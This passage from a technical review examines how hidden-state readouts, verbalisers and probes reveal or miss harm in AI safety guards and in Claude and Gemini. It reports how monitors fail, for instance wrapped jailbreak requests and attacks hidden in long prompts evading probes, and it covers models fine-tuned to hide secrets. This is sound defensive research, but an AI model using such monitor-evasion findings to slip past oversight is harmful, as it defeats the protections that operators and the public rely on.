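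A tuned lens fitted to the guard would make this worse. The final prediction at the verdict position is nearly always a label, so the lens would learn to predict the verdict from every layer. That could help find the layer where a verdict forms, but it wouldn't reveal a topic. A better plan is to fit the lens to the base model on ordinary text and read the guard at the end of the request, before it has to produce a label.

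Hazard categories are harder to read because their names are several tokens long. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a readout that derives a direction from each candidate phrase and compares it with the activation. An evaluator could use it to rank Llama Guard 3's 14 category names. But the guard's template lists all 14 before the request, so the activation may contain traces of every name whatever the user asks. The evaluator would have to subtract each category's average score over many requests from its score on the current one.

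### Passing the vector to a second model

A lens gives isolated words. Verbalisation gives sentences, by putting the guard's vector into a second model (the verbaliser) that can still write freely. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compare the main approaches. Patchscopes needs no training if the two models are the same. For a guard, the natural verbaliser is its base model:

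1. Run the guard on the request in its normal template, and save the vector at a chosen layer and token.
2. Give the base model a prompt such as "This request is about ?".
3. Replace the base model's vector at the question mark with the saved one.
4. Let the base model continue writing.

This can work only if guard training left the middle layers similar enough for the base model to use their vectors. The choice of verbaliser also matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to answer questions about its own activations, it named the right currency for 79% of countries. Ministral, from another model family, got none right from Llama's activations, even after the same kind of training.

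That training is called LatentQA. Its examples pair a model's activations with questions and answers about them, so the verbaliser learns to treat activations as a kind of input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to about a million examples. Some ask about a hidden system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the place where the activation came from. The oracle receives each activation *v* at a placeholder token, after its second layer:

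new *h* = old *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The added vector has the direction of *v* and the length of the vector it is added to, so activations of any size can be used.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on a general-purpose model and then used it, unchanged, on fine-tuned copies of that model. An evaluator would be doing the same when using an oracle on a guard. Some copies had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method, which used the logit lens. Other copies had learned facts about invented people. From a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, and untrained models about 5%.

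A third test most resembles the encoded requests that guards miss. The copies received an instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and had learned to follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the logit-lens method. This secret seems recoverable from the prompt alone, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets are. The oracle received activations from every token of the prompt, including the base64 string, and was built from a 70-billion-parameter model that may be able to read base64. It could have rebuilt the string and decoded the instruction itself.

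### How often the descriptions are wrong

The newest verbalisers are natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both models start as copies of the model under study and first train on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text.

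In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released. One judge model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, using only an autoencoder's description. Another compared each claim in the description with the source text.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly, % | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the source, % |
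|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 |

The descriptions are informative but mostly unsupported. For a text stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen description evidently reflected that the text was about a stage name, but it gave three different real names, all wrong. The last column isn't quite an error rate for the activation, because a model can represent things that its input never states. But invented names are errors, and an evaluator who read such a description of a guard's hidden state would have trouble telling which parts to believe.

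When Lek, Xia and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, so more training of the same kind doesn't help. Training rewards any wording that helps the second model rebuild the vector, whether or not it is true. A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

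Sampling an oracle repeatedly is an easy way to filter out some of its wrong answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time from a single token's activation. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter removes cases where the answers vary too much between samples, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the oracle gives every time.

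Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one task, their written answers were right half the time, no better than chance, but the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits had an AUROC of 0.83. An evaluator who uses a verbaliser on a guard should therefore check the verbaliser's probabilities as well as its written answers.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify, for example, the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay itself. So a verbaliser can bring out information that a model can't state when asked, which is what an evaluator of guards wants. Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims, but only in a short final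 stage, because longer use of this reward made the descriptions vague.

Bazzani and Mossing had less success when they tested whether descriptions of activations could reveal what influenced an answer. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using a description of the activation at the last mark. Performance rose early in training, but neither further training nor their improved autoencoder raised it again. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a description of a guard's hidden state is unlikely to reveal what caused its verdict.

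None of these studies tests a guard, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to use Patchscopes, LatentQA, an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder on one. The nearest evidence comes from other fine-tuned models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies trained to hide a word, and recovered the word from the difference for most copies. The same subtraction between a guard and its base model might isolate what guard training added, such as a policy category. But training a model to hide one word changes it much less than guard training does. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which also applies unmodified verbalisers to such copies, describes the changes to its copies as small added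 adapters.

### What a test on a guard would need

Li and colleagues showed that a verbaliser may report its own knowledge instead of the target model's. On questions such as the currency of a named country, Llama 3.1 averaged 64% both when given activations and when given only the plain text. In a stronger test, they trained the verbaliser, but not the target model, on facts about invented people. A verbaliser that relied only on the target's activations should not have been able to give these facts, but the one trained with LatentQA did so 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact.

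A test on a guard therefore has to start from content that the evaluator knows, and the verbaliser must not see the prompt. Suppose two requests end with the same sentence, "How do I kill the python?" One begins "My script has frozen" and the other "A snake got into my hen house". The evaluator takes the guard's vector at "python" in each, gives it to the verbaliser, and asks whether the word means a program or an animal. A third vector comes from an unrelated request and shows which way the verbaliser leans when it has to guess. The log-probabilities here are invented:

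| Source of the vector | "program" | "animal" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request about a script | −0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Request about a snake | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unrelated request | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

The evidence is that the difference rises by 0.4 with the vector from the first request and falls by 0.8 with the vector from the unrelated one, although the word and the question are the same. The verbaliser's answer to the first request, "program", is not evidence by itself, because the verbaliser also favours "program" with the unrelated request's vector. Lek, Xia and colleagues use a similar comparison, measuring how much more probable the right answer is after the matching description than after a description of a closely related text with a different answer.

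Even then, the verbaliser may only have picked up traces of "hen house" and drawn the conclusion itself. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by training another model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good as the verbaliser's on most of their tasks. For an encoded request, a simpler control is to give the verbaliser vectors from before the guard's first layer, which contain the letters of the cipher but no recovered meaning. If the verbaliser answers as well from those, it can solve the cipher itself, and its answers are not evidence that the guard did.

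The most convincing test would use information that only the guard was trained on. An evaluator could train a copy of the guard to treat a made-up word as the name of a poison, leave the verbaliser unchanged, and ask the verbaliser what the word refers to. Karvonen and colleagues reached 14% with invented people, which suggests that this test would need many made-up words.

Passing all these tests would show that the guard distinguishes the two meanings, but its verdict might still not depend on the distinction. To find out whether it does, the evaluator could swap the two "python" vectors inside the guard, run the remaining layers, and see whether the verdict scores move towards each other.

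### NExT-Guard: named features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder gives up free text for a fixed list of features, which removes the risk of invented sentences. It rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*h* − *b*))

rebuilt *h* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*

The vector *z* has many more entries than *h*, one per feature, and TopK sets all but the *k* largest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that the vector rebuilt from *z* is close to *h*. Because only a few features can be active at once, many features each come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of weapons. A person or another model then names each feature from the texts that activate it.

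Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, used such features to check a response while the protected model is still writing it. They applied the method to Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the version that writes labels, and to the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. To find features linked to harm, they ran texts labelled safe or unsafe through the model and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then scored every feature:

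*s* = (mean on unsafe texts − mean on safe texts) / (standard deviation on unsafe texts + standard deviation on safe texts)

Suppose feature A averages 4 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. Its score is 3 / 1.5 = 2. Feature B averages 6 and 1, but with standard deviations of 5 and 1, so its score is 5 / 6, or about 0.83. B reacts more strongly on average but less reliably. Fang and colleagues typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. The risk at each new token is the sum of those features' activations, each multiplied by the feature's score. If A's activation is 3 and B's is 2, they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 0.83, or about 7.7. The system stops the response when the total passes a threshold.

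Fang and colleagues compared autoencoders at layers 9, 18 and 27 on three datasets. F1 rose by roughly 20 points on average from layer 9 to layer 18 and stayed about the same at layer 27. Even without guard training, Qwen3-8B scored between 80 and 85 at the two later layers. Jiao and Anderson likewise found that general-purpose models already contained the distinction a readout needs for tool calls.

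The main claim is that the features outperform the guard they come from, and that the guard therefore has a "latent risk-awareness" beyond what its verdicts show. The F1 scores support this less than the averages suggest.

| F1 | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 88.9 | 75.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 88.8 | 63.2 |
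| BeaverTails, responses | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 82.9 | 85.1 |

On responses, the features score higher than the guard only on SafeRLHF and lower on the other two datasets. The guard's 75.0 on Aegis is close to the score the Qwen Team reports when "controversial" counts as safe. When it counts as unsafe, they report 91.4, which is higher than NExT-Guard's score. NExT-Guard's 14-point lead on Aegis may therefore come from how Fang and colleagues treated the "controversial" label. They also chose the features using training data from existing safety datasets, but ran the guard as released.

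It is also doubtful that these features explain the guard's verdicts. Fang and colleagues fed each text to the model after a plain "User:", without the guard's special tokens, because such tokens can produce extreme activations that disrupt the autoencoder. The features therefore describe different hidden states from those that produce the guard's normal verdicts. Fang and colleagues don't report testing whether switching off a feature changes a verdict. The paper also says in one place that the autoencoder is a public one trained on the base model, and in another that it was trained on Qwen3Guard. If it was trained on the base model, it could miss whatever guard training added.

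An evaluator can still use the features to identify what kind of harm is present. Fang and colleagues tested individual features as detectors of violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning, and higher-scoring features tended to detect these better. The features are named for the labelled examples they match, so a "violence" feature could be responding to violent vocabulary rather than violence itself, and the Linux request would be a fair test of that.

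An evaluator who already has a list of topics may not need a sparse autoencoder. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026), small classifiers used features from ten layers of Gemma 3 to label each token of a conversation with one of seven business topics. Classifiers that read the raw hidden states had to be several times larger to do as well. The same approach could label a guard's hidden states with Meta's 14 hazard categories. A sparse autoencoder has a clearer advantage when the evaluator doesn't know what to look for, because it can reveal a feature that nobody thought to label.

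### LR-Guard: an explanation on request

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built a guard that can output its reasoning on request, unlike the model NExT-Guard reads, which was never built to explain its decisions. They started from ARBITER, an earlier guard that writes out the best case for a prompt being safe, then the best case for it being unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. ARBITER takes nearly ten seconds per prompt to do this.

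LR-Guard replaces those three texts with 32 latent tokens, special tokens that have no meaning as words. Eight stand for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. They follow the prompt in the input, and the guard processes them all in one pass. Two LoRA adapters share a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- The guard adapter processes the prompt and the latent tokens, then writes the verdict and quotes any unsafe phrases.
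- The reconstruction adapter runs only on request, after the verdict. It reuses the guard adapter's stored computations up to the end of one of the three stages and writes out the reasoning for that stage.

Islam and colleagues trained both adapters together with three objectives. The first brings the hidden states at each group of latent tokens closer to ARBITER's hidden states for the matching text. The second rewards correct verdicts. The third rewards the reconstruction adapter for reproducing ARBITER's text, and it also adjusts the latent tokens so that they keep information needed for the explanation. Producing the verdict and quoted phrases takes about half a second, and adding all three texts brings the total to 2.8 seconds.

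The explanations resemble ARBITER's, with a semantic similarity between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that all three texts preserved the essential reasoning in 72 of them. But both checks use what ARBITER wrote about the prompt as the reference, so neither tests whether the explanation gives the reason for LR-Guard's own verdict. ARBITER's text may not give the true reason for ARBITER's verdict either.

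The reconstruction adapter receives stored computations for the instruction and the whole prompt as well as the latent tokens, so it could write a plausible case for and against the prompt while ignoring the latent tokens. Islam and colleagues don't report how well it does without the latent tokens. In 15 of the annotator's 100 examples, the reconstructed comparison didn't agree with the guard's verdict, so an operator who asked for the reasoning would get an argument that doesn't support the label.

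Islam and colleagues tested whether the latent tokens affect the verdict. At every layer, they replaced the hidden states at those tokens with the ones from another prompt of similar length. The guard's confidence in the original prompt's correct label rose on average when the other prompt had the same correct label, and generally fell when it had the opposite one. The latent tokens therefore influence the verdict, whereas most studies of guards don't establish that what they read has such an influence.

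This does not show that the guard weighs two cases, because the same result would appear if the latent tokens held only a provisional label. The other prompts were all ones that LR-Guard had classified correctly, so their states probably carried a clear signal of the label. Replacing only the eight tokens for the unsafe case would be more informative than exchanging all 32 at once, as Islam and colleagues did.

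The experiment also doesn't test the explanation. A direct test would apply the replacements that reverse a verdict, then run the reconstruction adapter on the altered states with the prompt unchanged. If the written comparison also reverses, the explanation depends on at least some of what determines the verdict. If the comparison still supports the old label, the explanation comes from the prompt.

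## Guards built to read hidden states instead of writing a verdict

TACIT and NExT-Guard, discussed in earlier sections, classify text from hidden states without writing a label. The readout's score is the verdict, so there is no separate verdict that might fail to reflect the information in the hidden states. But the readout may not be detecting harm itself, because it can perform well by responding to something that happened to accompany harm in its training examples.

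Some developers attach the hidden-state readout to a guard, or to a general-purpose model that runs as one. Anthropic and Google attach it to the protected model, which has to process the conversation anyway. This avoids most of the computation a separate guard would need, but results from Claude or Gemini are only indirect evidence about models like Llama Guard 3.

### SIREN

SIREN is the guard for prompts and responses that TACIT later extended to agent trajectories. Jiao and colleagues build it in five steps:

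1. Run each text through a frozen model, record the residual stream and the MLP activations at every layer, and average them over all the tokens.
2. At each layer, fit a linear probe for harm, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
3. Rank that layer's dimensions by the size of their weights, and keep the largest until they make up a set share of the total, usually 60% to 90%.
4. Multiply the kept values by a weight for the layer, based on how well its probe did on validation data.
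5. Join the values from all layers into one long vector, and train a small neural network on it to separate harmful from safe.

Suppose a layer's probe has four weights of size 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. With the share set at 75%, SIREN keeps the first two dimensions, which make up 80% of the total. The layer's own weight is

layer weight = (its F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

so three layers with F1 scores of 70, 75 and 79 get weights of 0, 0.56 and 1, and the worst layer drops out. Jiao and colleagues call the kept dimensions "safety neurons", though a large probe weight doesn't show that the model uses them.

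Selecting dimensions mainly makes the classifier smaller. On Llama-3.2-1B, 571 of the 32,706 dimensions give an average F1 of 84.0, 4,214 give 85.8, and all of them give 85.7. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN trains 14 million parameters, compared with about four billion for a fine-tuned guard of that size.

Jiao and colleagues applied SIREN to four general-purpose models and compared it with the guards that other developers had fine-tuned from the same models. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over seven benchmarks.

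| General-purpose model | SIREN reading that model | Written label of the guard made from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

The comparison has the same weakness as TACIT's, because SIREN was trained on 236,528 examples from the training sets of these seven benchmarks, while the guards were used as released. Jiao and colleagues also observe that SIREN's precision and recall are close on every benchmark, whereas the smallest Qwen3Guard has a recall of 95% on SafeRLHF and 63% on Aegis. They speculate that general-purpose models contain a consistent notion of harm, which safety fine-tuning may disturb. But training on every benchmark's labels would produce the same balance without any such notion.

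Like the TACIT study, the SIREN paper attributes the written label's weaker performance to its dependence on the last layer. But the best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B reaches an F1 of only about 79, below the 83.4 of Qwen3Guard's label. SIREN's lead must therefore come from combining layers, the larger classifier on top, or both.

A fairer test is Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces that the Qwen Team built and annotated by hand. SIREN beat the guards on traces from all three reasoning models, with an average F1 improvement of 11.2% at the 8B size. Familiarity with the benchmark is unlikely to explain this, because SIREN had no training data from it.

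### What guard training adds

SIREN can read the hidden states of both guards and general-purpose models, so comparing its scores on the two can test whether safety fine-tuning adds readable information. Its average F1 is 87.6 on Qwen3Guard-4B and 86.7 on plain Qwen3-4B. It is 87.1 on Llama Guard 3 8B and 86.3 on plain Llama-3.1-8B.

Guard training therefore raises SIREN's score by less than one point. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the whole difference could be noise. Jiao and colleagues gained about as much by combining the outputs of SIREN on three general-purpose models, which scored 87.7. Errors in the benchmarks' labels may also cap every method at about this level and hide a larger benefit. Still, the result agrees with the tool-call experiments, in which general-purpose models separated the matched pairs at least as well as the guards made from them.

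Within Llama Guard 3, the readout scores 87.1 and the written label 77.0. This ten-point gap probably overstates how much harm the guard detects internally but leaves out of its label. Some of the gap is surely due to policy, since SIREN learned the benchmarks' labels and the guard follows Meta's categories. Some may be due to the threshold, since resetting it gained Llama Guard 3 almost nine points on Jiao and Anderson's agent benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues don't report that adjustment for this comparison.

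### A verdict at every token

A guard that writes its label usually waits for the whole response. The Qwen Team therefore also released Stream Qwen3Guard, which has two classification heads that read the guard's own hidden states, not those of the model it protects. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, one head labels the user's prompt, which goes to the guard and the protected model at the same time. As the protected model writes, the guard receives each new token, and the other head labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The surrounding software decides whether to interrupt the response.

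*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the same change in another family of guards. Its predecessor wrote a label, and doing that after every token of a response would multiply the cost by the length of the label. The new version removes the part of the network that predicts words and puts a linear head on the last layer's vector:

P(unsafe) at token *t* = softmax(*W* *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

One pass through the model gives a verdict for every partial response.

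This head is similar to Llama Guard 3's verdict score because, with two classes, both depend on *h* along a single direction. Training chooses the head's direction freely instead of taking it from the stored vectors for "safe" and "unsafe", but the head still uses only the end of the computation. SIREN differs more, because it uses every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

SIREN needs no extra training to work token by token. Jiao and colleagues average the activations up to each token and apply the same classifier. On Think, SIREN caught more unsafe traces than Stream Qwen3Guard at the end of the passage that annotators had marked as unsafe, and at every later point tested, up to 256 tokens after it. The test measures recall on unsafe traces, not how often either guard would interrupt a safe one.

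They also estimate that a guard writing four tokens needs about four times SIREN's computation. Their formula counts the guard's four tokens but omits most of the work of reading the 128-token input, which both methods must do. If the input is counted in full, the guard does only about 2% more arithmetic than SIREN, although writing tokens one after another still adds delay. SIREN saves much more computation when it reads the protected model, whose hidden states already exist.

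### A probe on Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic uses this saving, meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected model, throughout each exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the guard's.

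Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, then weight each position's error by *e* raised to its averaged score. With averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight, so the opening can keep its low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives the most weight to any position the probe wrongly scores as harmful.

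The probe was tested by itself on about 7,000 exchanges between an earlier protected model, Claude Sonnet 4, and people paid to break the safeguards. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the Haiku guard, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its training labels came from another guard, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the probe's performance comes from that guard.

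Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than combining two guards, and the probe's and Haiku guard's scores were less correlated than the two guards' scores. This result is more encouraging than Karne's, in which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard together missed more requests than WildGuard alone.

| System | Compute, % of the earlier system's | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused, % |
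|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate guards for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe on Claude, then a guard | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The system saves a very large amount of compute because it escalates only about 5.5% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusal rate on a month of real traffic, without letting it act on its decisions. The rate is effectively an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the queries it would have refused may have been dangerous. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in an earlier Anthropic paper, but their own table gives 0.073% for the earlier system and lower rates for both systems without a probe.

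The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking implies. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### Probes on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, again the protected model. For comparison, they also asked Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

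| Rates in % | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
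| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

The last column also covers several test sets not shown in the table. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The averaged probe misses nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 4 and 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score instead solves this but causes more false alarms, since a high score on any one of the 900,000 harmless tokens is enough to trigger one. One probe of that kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. SIREN, like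 the averaged probe, averages over all tokens, so it would probably also miss attacks hidden in inputs of this length.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, which contradicts their claim that one version of their rolling probe outperforms all the prompted models. The best probe, with an error of 2.38, was one they trained on long prompts at 22 times the usual training cost. The advantage of probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted model. A combination that runs Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to its public Gemini services, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this step.

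### Reading only the last token

Many probes avoid the question of averaging by using only the last token of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on three protected models, using plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside text designed to get them past a model's safety training.

| Rates in % | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
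|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests caught when wrapped | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

On two other collections of plain requests, the probes caught at least 96.2%, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the misses on wrapped requests. Making the probe sixteen times as wide didn't reliably help. The wider probe caught 78.0% of the wrapped requests on Llama and only 55.7% on OLMo3.

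Doda argues that the harm is visible earlier in the prompt and has faded by the last token. In all 279 missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapping, the probe's score passed the threshold there. But the score also passes the threshold somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, so a high score partway through a prompt may reflect little more than an alarming word.

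Doda's alternative, offered as a diagnostic and not a defence, uses the whole sequence of vectors. It fits one statistical model to sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then checks which model makes a new sequence more probable. This caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest. But every wrapped prompt in the test was harmful, so the method could be reacting to the wrapping. Testing harmless requests in the same wrapping would show whether it is, but Doda doesn't report doing so.

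### Surface patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspected that probes on chat models learn the style of their training prompts. They trained classifiers on the last layer's vector at the last token in seven models. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same datasets. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which the classifiers had not trained on.

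In one control by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require hidden states. They also made harmful prompts harmless while keeping the grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When they reworded the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

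These results are strong evidence against the probes but weaker evidence against the hidden states, because better training data might have produced a better probe from the same vectors. In half of the tests on unseen datasets, the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of questions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. A probe could separate them almost perfectly by telling questions from instructions, and would then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as safe. The worst failures come from this pairing. SIREN had much broader training data and did well on Think, but Jiao and colleagues don't report how a word-counting classifier does on the same benchmarks.

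### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe on the protected model can also fail by detecting what the model is about to do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al.) reports that two positions in the prompt carry different information in three chat models, none of them a guard. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, the request's vector at the last token of the user's instruction lay closer to those of other harmful requests, but at the last token of the chat template it lay closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered.

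Zhao and colleagues steered the models to test whether they use these differences. They took harmless instructions, added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the instruction, changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction, taken at the end of the template, generally left them at "No".

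Adding the first direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, which would be hard to explain if the direction only made a model say yes. The previous result alone left that possibility open. The effect on refusals was much weaker in the other two models.

Latent Guard turns the finding into a monitor. It averages the vectors of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at the end of the instruction, then compares a new request with both averages at every layer:

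score = mean over layers of [cos(*h*, harmful average) − cos(*h*, harmless average)]

A positive score means that the prompt is classified as harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that the three protected models had handled wrongly. On harmful requests framed as persuasion, it caught 42%, 65% and 75% for the three models, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 7% and 18%. Latent Guard was also more accurate on harmless requests that the models had refused. Llama Guard 3 did better on some other sets, including one kind of disguised request to Qwen2, where it caught 91% and Latent Guard caught 54%.

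### Compared with the model's own refusals

A monitor on the protected model is useful only if it catches harmful prompts that the model wouldn't already refuse. Mishra and colleagues therefore treated refusal as a detector. Across 15 chat models and a set of reworded prompts, the median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

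| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, % (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 23 |
| Latent Guard, moved to the end of the template | 44 |
| Linear probe, end of the instruction, 2,000 examples per class | 32 |
| Word-counting classifier, same examples | 24 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, same examples | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 |

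The published version of Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch more in any. Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model. This reverses the earlier result, probably in large part because of the test prompts. Mishra and colleagues included harmful and harmless requests in the same kind of disguise, and Latent Guard was close to guessing on these. The share of harmful prompts it passed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where random guessing would give 1. The sum for Llama Guard 3 was 0.50.

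Moving Latent Guard to the end of the template helps, but there it mostly measures the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues put a number on this with the paired-model comparison described earlier, using how well each model's score predicts its own refusals where the two models disagree:

coupling = AUROC for model A + AUROC for model B − 1

If both models gave every prompt the same score, an AUROC of 0.7 for one would mean 0.3 for the other, and the coupling would be 0. For Latent Guard, the median coupling was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different information, but it weakens the case for the monitor they built on that claim. A score that follows the model's decision can catch requests that the model nearly refused, but it won't catch one that the model is fully willing to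 answer.

One result favours the probes. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words added, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of disguised harmless requests, while the models refused 4%.

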